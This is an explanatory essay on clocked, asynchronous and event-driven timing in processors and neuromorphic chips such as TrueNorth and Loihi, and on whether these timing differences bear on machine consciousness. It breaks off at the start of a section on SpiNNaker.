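# Clocked and event-driven timing in hardware, and whether the difference matters for minds

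## What it means for a machine or a brain to run in steps or in continuous time

A conventional processor can simulate a nerve cell by storing the cell's voltage as a number and recalculating it at regular intervals. The stored voltage stays constant between calculations. An engineer can also model the cell with a circuit in which charge collects on a capacitor. The voltage across the capacitor rises continuously until it reaches a threshold, and the circuit then emits a pulse. The circuit works without a clock, the periodic electrical signal that the processor uses to change all its stored values together.

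Nearly all everyday computers are clocked. Since the early 1990s engineers have also built neuromorphic chips, whose neuron-like units communicate by brief pulses. Many of these chips compute when a pulse arrives instead of when a clock ticks. Some philosophers and scientists think the difference matters for minds. They reason that nervous systems work in continuous time, so a machine that runs in steps may lack something that thought or experience requires. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "continuous time" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

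### A neuron as an equation

A nerve cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other cells raise or lower it. If the voltage rises far enough, the cell sends out a spike, an all-or-none pulse that lasts about a millisecond. One cell's spikes all have roughly the same shape, so the shape cannot carry information. The online textbook Neuronal Dynamics, in its section *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, therefore treats each spike as an event at a precise moment.

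The simplest model of this kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the membrane as a capacitor with a slow leak. Part of any incoming current I charges the capacitor (capacitance C), and the rest escapes through the leak (resistance R). Adding up the two parts and multiplying by R gives

τ · du/dt = −(u − E) + R · I

Here u is the membrane voltage, E is its resting value, and τ = R · C is the time constant, around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest and the second drives it away. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets u to a lower value, from which the equation applies again.

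The leak makes the neuron sensitive to the time between inputs. If τ is 10 milliseconds and two small pulses arrive 2 milliseconds apart, 82 percent of the first pulse's effect remains when the second arrives, and together they may reach a threshold that neither could reach alone. If they arrive 50 milliseconds apart, less than 1 percent remains.

The same equation shows how the stepped simulation and the circuit differ. Suppose a steady current would, without a threshold, raise the voltage 1.5 times as far above rest as the threshold. Starting from rest, the neuron fires after 10.99 milliseconds. With about 3 percent more current, it fires after 10.36 milliseconds. A simulation that computes the voltage exactly, but with a time step (the interval by which it advances the model neuron) of one millisecond, detects both crossings at its eleventh step. A short enough time step would distinguish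 them.

Even this small model combines discrete and continuous change. The voltage changes smoothly until the reset, while a spike either happens or does not, though it can happen at any moment. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya (2019), in *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents*, likewise describe nervous systems as combining analog computation with digital communication. *Discrete Event System Modeling of Neuromorphic Circuits* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It models a neuron's states and the transitions between them as discrete but the timing of events as continuous, because neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, can shift that timing smoothly.

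### State and time are separate choices

A system can be discrete or continuous both in the values its variables can take and in when those values can change. Continuous variables can take any value within a range, while discrete variables can take only a countable set of values. TU Delft's *Classification of systems* defines a continuous-time system as one whose inputs and outputs can change at any instant, and a discrete-time system as one whose signal values matter only at separate instants. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of system, which Jungwirth and Crowe (2022), in the US Army report *Continuous-Time Pipeline Level-Crossing Analog-to-Digital Converter*, use to sort methods of signal processing.

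| | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete state** | Clocked digital processor | Asynchronous digital circuit |
| **Continuous state** | Switched-capacitor circuit | Analog neuron circuit |

The processor and the analog neuron are the two machines from the opening. The other two cells are less familiar, and they show most clearly that the ideas are distinct.

A switched-capacitor circuit stores a quantity as charge, which can take any value but moves only when switches open and close. *From Continuous Time to Discrete Time* (Moschytz, 2019) describes such a circuit as quantized only in time. *A Biological-Realtime Neuromorphic System in 28 nm CMOS* (Mayr, Partzsch and colleagues, 2014) presents a chip with 64 neurons built this way. The chip stores each neuron's membrane voltage on a small capacitor and updates all the neurons in turn, once every 0.62 milliseconds. Although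 the voltages are analog, its designers say the chip behaves like a simulator with a fixed time step.

A system can also combine discrete values with continuous time. *A Continuous-Time Programmable Digital FIR Filter* (Li, Shepard and Tsividis, 2005) describes a digital audio filter without a clock. Its input stage emits a pulse whenever the incoming sound wave crosses one of a fixed set of voltage levels, with a one-bit label for up or down. The levels are discrete, but a crossing can happen at any moment. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (Oliveira Gomes and Rontani, 2026) describes an ordinary reconfigurable chip with part of its logic running unclocked, as a network of 196 spiking neurons. Each neuron keeps a whole-number count that goes up with excitatory spikes and down with inhibitory ones, and most neurons fire at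 a count of four. A representative spike lasted 2.07 nanoseconds. The chip's clocked input and output circuits had a 10-nanosecond period, which was too coarse to register exactly when the spike occurred.

"Asynchronous", "continuous" and "analog" therefore mean different things. Asynchronous hardware has no shared clock. Its parts coordinate through local signals, and the values they hold may be discrete or continuous. "Continuous" can describe either values or time, so the word is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which. "Analog" has the least settled meaning. Many writers use it as a synonym for continuous, but the philosopher Corey Maley, cited in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a kind of representation in which a physical magnitude increases and decreases with the magnitude it represents. By that definition, a stack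 of coins whose height represents a sum is analog, even though it grows in jumps.

The engineering literature often conflates these distinctions. In *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025), a table contrasting conventional and neuromorphic computers equates "synchronous" with "clock-driven" and "asynchronous" with "event-driven". But event-driven only means that computation happens when an event such as a spike arrives, and a clocked chip can also leave a neuron alone until then. *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017) is more careful, noting that digital systems are usually clocked and analog ones usually are not, but that this rule often fails in neuromorphic hardware. The confusion predates both papers. In *New Class of Digital Signal Processor Wipes Out Wasted Power* (2008), Yannis Tsividis, the co-designer of the clockless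 filter, told IEEE Spectrum that it had bothered him for years that digital processing was practically synonymous with discrete time.

Eliasmith (2000) points out in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?* that we can say whether the brain runs in steps or in continuous time only relative to a time scale. He calls a system discrete in time relative to a given time step if its state stays constant throughout each step, apart from short transitions. He then argues that the brain is discrete at a time step of about 1 millisecond. If exact spike times mattered, each spike would carry infinite information, since writing down a real number takes infinitely many digits. Noise rules this out because axons and synapses blur the timing. In the experiments he cites, coding efficiency peaked when spike times were measured to about 0.4 milliseconds and fell with finer measurement.

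The argument is good evidence that very fine timing carries no usable information between neurons. But it does not satisfy his own definition, because membrane voltages do not hold still for a millisecond and then move, and spikes do not line up on a common grid. A process can have limited precision without changing in steps, just as a blurred photograph can have limited resolution without having pixels.

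### Four temporal properties

Someone who credits brains with continuous time, and denies it to computers, might have any of four properties in mind:

- *Absence of a global clock*: no single signal sets the moment at which all parts of the system change.
- *Continuous change of state*: the relevant variables pass through all intermediate values instead of jumping.
- *Duration dependence*: what the system does or is depends on how long its processes take, and not only on their order.
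- *Real-time coupling*: the system and its surroundings influence each other at rates that neither can suspend.

Brains plausibly have all four, which is why they are easy to confuse. Machines pull them apart.

Ordinary asynchronous digital circuits differ little from clocked ones except in lacking a clock. Each stage passes data on with a request signal, then waits for the next stage to acknowledge it. A delay at any stage makes the result late but does not change it because, as Li and colleagues observe, such designs preserve only the order of the data. Their own filter, also digital and clockless, could not work this way because the intervals between pulses carried the information. They left out the acknowledgement because a stage that could delay the one before it would have stretched the intervals and distorted the sound.

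Running in continuous time does not guarantee that durations affect a system's output either. In *Determinism in the Undetermined*, Yan, You and colleagues (2026) study spiking networks that run in continuous time, without a clock, and conserve electrical charge. They prove that if signals never loop back, the total output depends only on the total input charge, regardless of when the spikes occur. With loops, timing can matter again. The brain is full of loops, so the theorem is no reason to think that timing doesn't matter in brains.

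A system can change continuously even when only its final state matters. For example, an analog circuit can settle smoothly to a resting voltage, which a clocked converter then reads out. Only the final voltage counts, and nothing outside the circuit has to keep pace with it. A system can also change continuously without being coupled to its surroundings in real time. *Harnessing Slow Dynamics in Neuromorphic Computation* (2019) divides analog neuromorphic hardware into real-time and accelerated kinds. Voltages change just as smoothly in an accelerated chip, but its neurons run too fast to interact naturally with speech or a moving limb.

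Duration dependence can occur without the other three properties. A program on an ordinary clocked computer might search for a short delivery route for ten seconds, then print the best one it has found. On a faster processor, it prints a better route. The time each operation takes changes the result, even though the machine is clocked, moves in steps and interacts with nothing while it searches.

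Real-time coupling can also occur in a clocked machine. In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein discuss the version of *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600, a home console with a slow clocked processor. A television of the period drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds, without pausing. The program had to rewrite the graphics data in the middle of a line, just before the electron beam reached the second half of the screen. If it did this too early or too late, the maze would appear incorrectly.

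That example has duration dependence built in, and this pair of properties is the hardest to separate. A digital thermostat comes close to separating them. It and the room affect each other, neither can suspend the other, and a response at any time within the next minute works equally well. But if the thermostat is slow enough, the room overheats. Coupling to a world that does not stop probably always brings some deadline, however loose. The delivery-route program shows that a deadline does not require such coupling.

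Processes differ in how much they depend on duration. A process may depend only on the order of events, on relative timing (the ratios between intervals), or on absolute timing (the intervals in seconds). The switched-capacitor chip shows the difference between the last two. Mayr and colleagues derived all its time constants from the clock, so raising the clock rate a hundredfold shortens the update cycle from 0.62 milliseconds to 6.2 microseconds and shrinks all other intervals in proportion. The relative timing inside the chip stays the same, and nominally so do its results. But they designed the chip to exchange signals with living neurons in a dish, and it would lose that coupling because the neurons would not speed up to match.

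### Three questions about timing

Campero and colleagues use "consciousness" to mean phenomenal experience. A system has it if there is "something it is like" to be that system, as there is for a person scraping a knee or tasting chocolate, but presumably not for a stone.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The whole pattern of these relations in a system is its functional organization. Computational functionalism, the version most common in debates about machines, holds that computational organization determines whether a system is conscious.

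The substrate is the physical material and mechanism that implements the organization, such as living cells in a brain or transistors in a chip. Functionalists think the substrate matters only to the extent that it can support the right organization. Opponents think some physical feature of brains matters in its own right.

We can ask three questions about any difference in timing: whether it changes what the system does, whether it changes the system's functional organization, and whether it changes if the system has experience or what that experience is like.

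Two systems can produce the same output from the same input and still be organized differently inside. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, both put a list in order, but they use different steps. A clocked and an unclocked network might likewise behave identically but be organized differently, or they might share an organization at one level of description and differ at a finer one.

How the third question relates to the second depends on whether functionalism is true. If it is, changing a system's timing without changing its organization doesn't change its experience, and the only dispute left is whether timing is part of the organization. Campero and colleagues lean towards including it. They read the worry about physical time as a call for a richer idea of computation, which digital machines could still satisfy. They classify the claim that consciousness requires analog processing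 as much stronger, since it would rule out every digital system, though they add that it would not rule out neuromorphic AI. That exemption is too broad, because many neuromorphic chips are digital, including the clockless one that counts spikes in whole numbers.

Someone who thinks experience depends on the physical substrate can accept that two machines behave alike and are organized the same way, and still hold that only one of them feels anything. They then need to explain which of the four temporal properties makes the difference, and why.

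## How a clocked processor makes steps out of continuous voltages

A processor represents each bit as a voltage, perhaps close to zero for a 0 and close to 0.7 volts for a 1. These voltages cannot change instantly, because a logic gate has to charge or drain the wire it drives and the gates at the far end, which together act as a capacitor. According to *Timing Analysis*, a lecture from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, the voltage follows an exponential curve, and the output counts as a 1 only after it passes a threshold. The leaky neuron in the previous section charges in the same way, but hundreds of millions of times more slowly.

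The voltages in a clocked machine change continuously, and designers create its steps by controlling when one part of the circuit reads another.

### One clock cycle

A clocked processor turns continuous voltages into steps using flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. When the clock signal rises from low to high (the clock edge), a flip-flop copies its input to its output, then holds that output until the next edge. Logic gates between the flip-flops compute the next values from the current ones.

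MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) builds a flip-flop from two latches in a row. A latch passes its input through while it is open and keeps the last value when it closes. The clock opens one latch as it closes the other, so there is never a clear path from input to output. With only one latch, a new value could run through the logic, return while the latch was still open, and change it again in the same step. The course compares the arrangement to the escapement of a mechanical clock, which lets a gear advance only one tooth at a time.

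Georgia Tech's *Sequential Logic Timing* explains that all the flip-flops copy their inputs at a clock edge, and the new values then spread through the gates. Signals arrive at different times because some paths are longer than others, so a gate may briefly produce a wrong value, called a glitch, before it settles. Glitches in the logic do no harm if they end before the next edge. Asynchronous circuits lack this protection, and *An ASIC Design Flow for High-Level Synthesis of Asynchronous Circuits* (2026) notes that they must avoid glitches altogether because they have to operate correctly in continuous time.

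A flip-flop reads its input reliably only if the input holds still for a short time before the edge (the setup time) and a short time after it (the hold time). The setup requirement limits how fast the clock can run:

clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + setup time + skew

The register delay is how long a flip-flop takes to output its new value after a clock edge. The logic delay is how long a signal takes to travel the slowest path to the next flip-flop. Skew is the difference between the times when the same clock edge reaches the two flip-flops.

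A 1 GHz chip has a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Harris and Harris (2007), in *Sequential Logic Design*, use a register delay of 50 picoseconds and a setup time of 60. If the skew is 40 picoseconds, 850 remain for the logic. They use a delay of 35 picoseconds per gate, so a signal can pass through up to 24 gates in a row in one period.

Hold time sets the opposite limit, on how soon a new value may arrive. In the same example, the earliest change reaches the next flip-flop 55 picoseconds after the clock edge, but the old value has to stay for 70. Harris and Harris fix this by adding a gate solely to delay the signal. Slowing the clock would not help, because the hold condition does not depend on the clock period. According to the WPI lecture, an uncorrected fault of this kind can make the flip-flop take in the new value one edge early.

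Engineers design the circuit so that, when both conditions hold, the exact speed of the gates has no effect on the sequence of stored values. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of Intel, which sells chips of one design at different clock rates, such as 1.7 and 2 GHz, because manufacturing leaves some with faster gates than others. If two of these chips run the same program at 1.7 GHz, their flip-flops go through the same states, even though the voltages between edges follow slightly different curves.

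Eliasmith's definition of discrete time fits the flip-flops well, because their outputs change for about 50 picoseconds and then hold steady for 950. The definition doesn't fit the gates on the slowest path, which may still be changing 900 picoseconds after the clock edge. Whether a processor moves in steps therefore depends on which voltages we count as its state. Engineers count the stored ones, because the rest of the machine uses the other voltages only after they settle.

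### Skew, gating and separate clocks

Getting one clock signal to every flip-flop at nearly the same time takes a good deal of hardware. One common layout is the H-tree, a branching pattern of wires that gives every endpoint the same distance from the source. Fast chips often use a mesh of wires instead. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Clock Distribution Network with Backside Clock Mesh in BSPDN Architecture*, simulated part of a neural-network accelerator in which the clock has to reach 72,829 endpoints. Moving the mesh to the back of the silicon wafer and optimizing where it connects to the circuits reduced skew across the chip by 40 percent on average over four designs, but did not eliminate it.

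Skew between distant corners of a chip matters less than skew between neighbouring circuits. Circuits that exchange data directly are usually close together, so *Gradient Clock Synchronization with Practically Constant Local Skew* (2025) identifies local skew as the limit on clock rate. Two distant flip-flops can change at noticeably different times without causing an error if no signal passes between them within a cycle. The section on the states between computed steps examines an argument about machine consciousness that starts from skew.

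Designers also stop the clock in parts of a chip, a technique called clock gating. The clock network can account for up to 40 percent of a chip's switching power, according to *Reversing the Clock* (Tommasone, Karadağ and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs the clock network of a commercial chip from electron-microscope images. That chip can turn off its main clock network while a small communication interface keeps running to detect outside signals. The flip-flops in the gated part keep their values and take no steps. Gating is one way for a clocked chip to work in an event-driven manner.

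Larger chips have several clocks. A region whose flip-flops share one clock is called a clock domain. NVIDIA's programming documentation for *cuda.bindings.nvml.ClockType* lists four clock domains for its graphics processors: graphics, the multiprocessors that do most of the arithmetic, memory, and video. The idea of building a whole chip from separately clocked islands goes back to Daniel Chapiro's 1984 Stanford doctoral thesis, described in *Bisynchronous FIFOs and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Chapiro saw that a single clock would become unworkable as chips grew, and proposed that the islands exchange data asynchronously.

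*A Fine-Grained GALS SoC with Pausible Adaptive Clocking in 16 nm FinFET* describes a machine-learning accelerator that Fojtik, Keller and colleagues built in this style at NVIDIA, with 19 independent clock domains on 4 square millimetres. Each domain generates its own clock from a loop of gates on the same power supply as the logic. When the supply voltage dips, the logic and the clock slow together, so the designers did not have to set a slow fixed rate to allow for dips. The chip performed 10 percent better than it did with one global clock at the same voltage.

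This accelerator is ordinary digital hardware, yet it has the first of the four temporal properties, the absence of a global clock. Someone who thinks a mind needs that property must accept that this chip meets the requirement, or say how small a clocked island must be not to matter. An island the size of a single neuron circuit would presumably be harmless, and it is not obvious why one with a few million transistors would be worse.

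### When a signal changes at the wrong moment

Designers can check that every signal within one clock domain satisfies the setup and hold conditions, but they cannot do this for a key press or a signal from another domain, which may change just as a flip-flop reads it.

A latch stores its bit in a loop of two inverters, gates that output the opposite of their input. One side of the loop is high and the other low, and each holds the other in place. If the clock edge catches the input halfway through a change, both sides can start near the same middle voltage. The latch is then metastable, like a ball balanced on top of a bump. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, adds that this middle voltage usually doesn't reach the flip-flop's output, which will look like a proper 0 or 1 but may switch later than it should.

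The loop amplifies any small difference V between its two sides, at a rate proportional to the difference itself:

dV/dt = V/τ, so V(t) = V₀ · exp(t/τ)

A voltage difference that starts at V₀ takes a time of τ · ln(V₁/V₀) to grow to a readable difference V₁, where τ is a time constant of the circuit, usually close to the delay of one gate. If τ is 20 picoseconds, each halving of V₀ adds about 14 picoseconds. The delay has no upper limit, because V₀ can be as small as you like.

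Engineers do not know V₀ in any particular case, so they calculate how often trouble will occur. Suppose that a change in the data within a short window T_w around the clock edge makes the latch metastable. If the data changes at random moments, this happens T_w · f_clock · f_data times per second. The chance that the latch is still undecided after a settling time t is exp(−t/τ). Multiplying the two gives the failure rate, and inverting that gives the mean time between failures:

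MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T_w · f_clock · f_data)

If τ and T_w are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 GHz and the data changes 100 million times per second, the latch becomes metastable 2 million times per second. It fails about once every four minutes if it has 0.4 nanoseconds to settle, and about once every 3,700 years if it has 0.8 nanoseconds.

A larger τ makes failures much more frequent, because the failure rate depends exponentially on the ratio of settling time to τ. Ginosar gives a case in which low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds. Even if the data changes only a thousand times per second, a circuit given one nanosecond to settle fails every minute or two on average. With three nanoseconds, the average time between failures exceeds a thousand years.

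Designers usually provide this time by adding a second flip-flop that reads the first one's output one clock cycle later. Apart from rare failures, the second flip-flop then outputs a clean 0 or 1. But a signal that arrives close to the clock edge may come through after one cycle or after two, and a minute difference in voltage can determine which. Uncertainty about the voltage thus becomes uncertainty about a whole number of steps. Ginosar describes a spacecraft that broke down in testing because its designers had sent one signal through two such circuits in parallel. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, and the mismatch switched on so many units that the power supply blew up.

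### Why no circuit can always decide in time

A better flip-flop could make these failures rarer, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that no flip-flop could rule them out. The title refers to the ass that starves because it cannot choose between two equal bales of hay. Lamport claimed that no device can make a discrete decision about a continuously varying input within a bounded time.

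The argument also applies to a device that must determine which of two events, A or B, came first. By a fixed deadline, the device has to output 5 volts if A came first and 0 volts if B did. Let x be the time by which A precedes B, negative if B comes first. When x is large and positive, the output at the deadline is 5 volts, and when x is large and negative, it is 0. If the output at the deadline is a continuous function of x, it must be 2.5 volts for some value of x in between. For a range of x around that value, the device has not decided by the deadline. A later deadline can shrink this range but not eliminate it, because the same reasoning applies to every deadline.

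Lamport argues that giving the device a rule for close calls, such as "if in doubt, choose A", does not solve the problem, because the device must then decide whether it is in doubt, which is the same kind of decision. Random noise does not solve it either. Noise makes it hard to keep a device undecided on purpose, but it is as likely to push the device towards its balance point as away from it.

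The argument depends on continuity, an assumption Lamport treats more cautiously. He describes a device that reads a bit from the spin of an electron, which measurement always finds either up or down, and explains why it would still sometimes fail to give an answer in time. He admits that this is one example, not a general proof for quantum mechanics. He also points out that no experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time. Engineers can take from the principle that a decision may occasionally last far longer than expected. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason.

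Metastability also occurs in circuits without a clock, but they can handle it differently. A clocked circuit has to use whatever value it has at the next edge, with a small risk of error, whereas an asynchronous circuit can wait until the decision is complete, with a small risk of a long delay. The chip that Fojtik and colleagues built can also wait, by delaying a domain's next clock edge until the metastability has resolved.

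The same limit applies to brains if they are continuous physical systems. Lamport suggests that perception involves decisions of this kind, since it sorts a continuous range of light patterns into chairs, tables and dogs. A driver who hesitates at a traffic light that has just turned yellow may be in much the same position as the latch.

### Three meanings of "step"

The steps described so far are clock cycles. People also use "step" in a different sense for two other things, which usually last far longer than a cycle.

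A simulated network's time step is the amount of model time that each update covers. A program with a one-millisecond time step on a 1 GHz processor must finish each step within a million clock cycles to keep pace with real neurons. If a step takes five million cycles, the simulation runs five times too slowly, but the step still advances the neurons by one millisecond. Halving the clock rate also makes the program take longer without changing the numbers it computes. The switched-capacitor chip of Mayr and colleagues is an exception because its designers tied the update interval to the clock.

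A language model typically produces text in token steps. In each step, the hardware runs the whole network to choose one token, which is a word or a piece of one. At 50 tokens per second, a token step lasts 20 milliseconds, or 20 million cycles of a 1 GHz clock. Unlike a time step, a token step represents no particular amount of model time, because an ordinary language model's equations don't specify the time between tokens.

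An objection to machines that run "in steps" can be right about one kind of step and wrong about another. The simulation in the previous section missed the difference between two firing times because its time step was too long. A processor with a clock ten times as fast would finish the same simulation sooner, but the time step would still be too long to capture the difference.

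## How event-driven chips keep time

A chip can have no clock in most of its circuits and still advance its neurons in time steps. Modha, who led the development of IBM's neuromorphic chip TrueNorth, wrote in 2014 that the chip "has no clock". But *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) describes a global 1 kHz clock that advances all the chip's neurons in 1-millisecond steps. Modha's statement is roughly true of the circuits that carry signals around the chip, but not of the neurons.

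TrueNorth and Loihi keep all their neurons on the same time step, and SpiNNaker updates its neurons when timers go off. General accounts of the field often leave this out. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), for example, lists "event-driven rather than clock-synchronous arithmetic" among the principles of neuromorphic computing, and names these three and BrainScaleS-2 as representative platforms. Of the four, only BrainScaleS-2 has neurons whose voltages change continuously.

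### Handshakes in place of clock edges

A clocked circuit reads its data at the next clock edge, so its designers have to make sure the data will be ready by then. The parts of an asynchronous circuit signal to each other when they are ready. One common method is the four-phase handshake:

1. The sender puts data on its wires and raises a request signal.
2. The receiver stores the data and raises an acknowledge signal.
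3. The sender lowers the request.
4. The receiver lowers the acknowledgement, and the next transfer can begin.

The steps always happen in this order, but each can take as long as it needs.

The receiver must not store the data until every bit has arrived. In the bundled-data method, designers delay the request signal so that it arrives after the slowest bit, so they still have to estimate how slow that bit could be. *Core interface optimization for multi-core neuromorphic processors* (Su, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar problem in a memory that looks up where a spike should go. The usual design waits a fixed time, including a safety margin, before it acknowledges that the search is over. The paper's version acknowledges when it senses that current has stopped flowing through the memory, and it handled about 40 percent more searches per second.

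The other method, dual-rail encoding, needs no such estimate. Each bit has two wires, one that goes high for 1 and one that goes high for 0. If both wires are low, the bit has not arrived. The data is complete when one wire of every pair is high.

A circuit can check for this with Muller C-elements, named after the computer scientist David Muller. A C-element's output becomes 1 when both its inputs are 1, becomes 0 when both are 0, and otherwise stays as it was. If A and B are the inputs and C is the present output, then

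next output = A·B + C·(A + B)

where · means "and" and + means "or". A tree of C-elements can combine the reports from all the bits into one signal. It goes high when the last bit arrives and low again only when every wire has reset. An ordinary "and" gate would go low as soon as the first wire reset, and the sender might start a new transfer too early. A flip-flop holds its value until the next clock edge, and a C-element holds its value until its inputs agree.

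### A spike as an address

A chip with thousands of neurons has no room for a separate wire between every pair that might communicate. Most neuromorphic chips use address-event representation instead, which Mahowald and Sivilotti first proposed for an artificial vision system, according to *A UDP Packet Format Establishing Adress Event Representation Communication* (2025). When a neuron fires, the chip sends the neuron's number over a shared set of wires, and a table at the other end lists the synapses that should receive the spike. For example, neuron 37 in a group of 256 sends the eight-bit number 37. The moment the message arrives serves as the time of the spike, so the message doesn't need to include it.

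This works only if messages arrive promptly, but two neurons can fire at once. A circuit called an arbiter then lets one use the wires while the other waits. The arbiter has to determine which request came first, and Lamport argued that no device can always do this by a deadline. Like other asynchronous circuits, the arbiter can wait for a result when the requests arrive almost together.

Su and colleagues simulated several arbiters for a group of 256 neurons:

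| Arbiter | One neuron fires | All 256 fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 2.1 ns | 436.9 ns |
| Token ring | 102.7 ns | 178.4 ns |
| Hierarchical tree | 2.0 ns | 194.4 ns |

The last column gives the time until the final address leaves. In a token ring, permission to send passes from neuron to neuron, which is efficient when all of them have spikes to send but slow when only one does. The hierarchical tree, the authors' own design, divides the neurons into clusters and sends every waiting spike from one cluster before moving to another. An earlier spike in a different cluster can therefore leave after a later one, so the arbiter can reorder spikes as well as delay them.

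These errors are usually tiny compared with the time scale of the neurons. A delay of 437 nanoseconds is less than a twenty-thousandth of a typical 10-millisecond time constant. But if the chip's neurons run a thousand times faster than biological ones, their time constant shrinks to 10 microseconds, and the same delay is more than 4 percent of that.

Events can wait longer when they travel between chips or come from a large sensor. Qiao and Indiveri (2019), in *A bi-directional Address-Event transceiver block*, measured at least 28.6 million events per second on a two-way link, or about 35 nanoseconds per event. At that rate, if a thousand neurons fired together, the last spike would cross about 35 microseconds after the first. On faster links, some designers have dropped the handshake because waiting for each acknowledgement would waste too much of the link's capacity. If spikes cross a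 network with unpredictable delays, their arrival times no longer reliably show when they were sent, so the sender has to attach a time to each one.

### One circuit for many neurons

Signals travel and change about a million times faster in silicon than in a brain. *SENECA* (Tang, Vadivel and colleagues, 2023) explains that this makes it sensible for one physical circuit to update many model neurons in turn, a technique called time-multiplexing. Each TrueNorth core has one physical circuit for 256 model neurons, and each core of the first Loihi has one for up to 1,024. Of the digital chips the paper compares, only the small µBrain has a separate circuit for every neuron.

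The circuit loads a neuron's state from memory, updates it, stores it again and moves on to the next neuron. Between updates, the stored state doesn't change. By Eliasmith's definition, such a neuron is discrete in time, even if no clock drives the circuit that updates it.

Time-multiplexing also spreads out events that are simultaneous in the model. Tang and colleagues' SENECA chip has eight neuron circuits per core. If an incoming spike affects 2,048 neurons, the circuits need 256 rounds to process it, and the last neurons receive it roughly a microsecond after the first. This delay rarely matters for neurons with time constants of milliseconds.

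SENECA computes only when an event arrives, but its cores are clocked. Its designers considered removing the clocks inside the cores, but decided that asynchronous circuits take too much design effort and that a clocked circuit can save energy by finishing its work quickly and switching off its clock.

### TrueNorth: a shared tick

TrueNorth has 4,096 cores and about a million neurons. A signal to all the cores, normally sent a thousand times per second, starts each time step, or tick. Each core then goes through its 256 neurons one by one. It collects the spikes that are due, updates each neuron's state and sends out any new spikes. When it finishes, it waits for the next tick.

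Most of the circuits that do this are asynchronous. Lecture slides from the University of Utah describe the neuron circuit as clocked, but active only when a controller sends it instructions. The controller, the memory that schedules spikes, and the network that carries them work without a clock. *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (2020) describes the controller as an asynchronous circuit with 269 states that maintains the core's "global synchronous behavior".

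Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, give the equation for each tick:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t) · wᵢ + L

V is the neuron's state and t is the tick number. Each xᵢ is 1 if a spike arrived on input i and 0 if not, wᵢ is the strength of that input, and L is a fixed leak. If V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The leak changes V by the same amount every tick, whereas the leaky neuron in the first section loses a fixed proportion of its voltage in a given time.

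In the equation, two spikes that arrive in the same tick are simultaneous, even if they are 0.9 milliseconds apart. Two spikes 0.1 milliseconds apart count as a full tick apart if they fall on opposite sides of a tick boundary. The equation also has no term for how long a tick lasts. Esser and colleagues ran networks for recognizing images and sounds at 1,200 to 2,600 ticks per second, with one classification per tick. A faster tick makes the chip finish sooner, but the same series of inputs still produces the same outputs.

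*Cognition and Consciousness Entwined* criticizes TrueNorth for updating on the tick of a clock, which it wrongly equates with giving every connection between neurons the same delay. According to the Utah slides, each neuron's record includes a four-bit delivery time, so spikes from different neurons can take different numbers of ticks to arrive. The fair criticism is that every delay must be a whole number of ticks.

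### Loihi: waiting for the slowest core

Intel's Loihi chip runs in time steps that have no fixed length. Its cores work asynchronously, and each signals its neighbours when it has finished the current step. The next step begins when all the cores have finished, an arrangement called barrier synchronization. *An Asynchronous Multi-core Accelerator for SNN inference* (2024) adds that these signals push out any spikes still travelling through the network, so none arrives a step late. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) describes a Loihi system that synchronized 98,304 cores this way.

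Suppose the slowest core needs 7 microseconds for one step and 4 for the next, because fewer spikes arrive. The first step takes at least 7 microseconds and the second can take little more than 4, although both advance the model by the same amount, perhaps a millisecond. A quiet network therefore advances through model time faster than a busy one. This doesn't affect the neurons' equations, which use model time rather than the physical duration of each step.

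Loihi 2 works the same way. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, estimate the length of a step as the largest of five times:

step time ≈ max(neuron updates, synaptic operations, memory reads, traffic on the busiest link, barrier)

Each of the first three terms refers to the core with the most work of that kind. The formula gives a lower limit on the time because the chip cannot overlap the different kinds of work perfectly, but its estimates correlated with measured times at 0.97 or better.

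In one test, Timcheck and colleagues changed only which cores a network's neurons occupied, so the network performed the same calculation in every layout. Some layouts made the traffic much more congested than others, and their steps took much longer. An X-shaped layout was the fastest.

Loihi 2 thus has no global clock signal, but its barriers do much of what a clock would do. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes the chip's cores as asynchronous but also says that they maintain a global algorithmic time step. Anyone who thinks a mind can't have a global clock has to say whether a barrier counts as one. Loihi 2 meets the requirement if it rules out a periodic signal from outside the network, but not if it rules out making every neuron wait for all the others.

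Newer designs still use barriers. *AIGOR* (2026) presents an event-driven architecture in which every core exchanges a message with every other core at each time step. The number of messages rises steeply as cores are added, so *AIGOR* proposes that cores synchronize only with their nearest neighbours. Neighbouring cores would then never be more than about one step apart, but cores ten links apart might be up to ten steps apart. The whole chip would never be on the same step at once. The results could still be the same, provided that each spike reached its target in the right step.

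### SpiNNaker: a timer in every core

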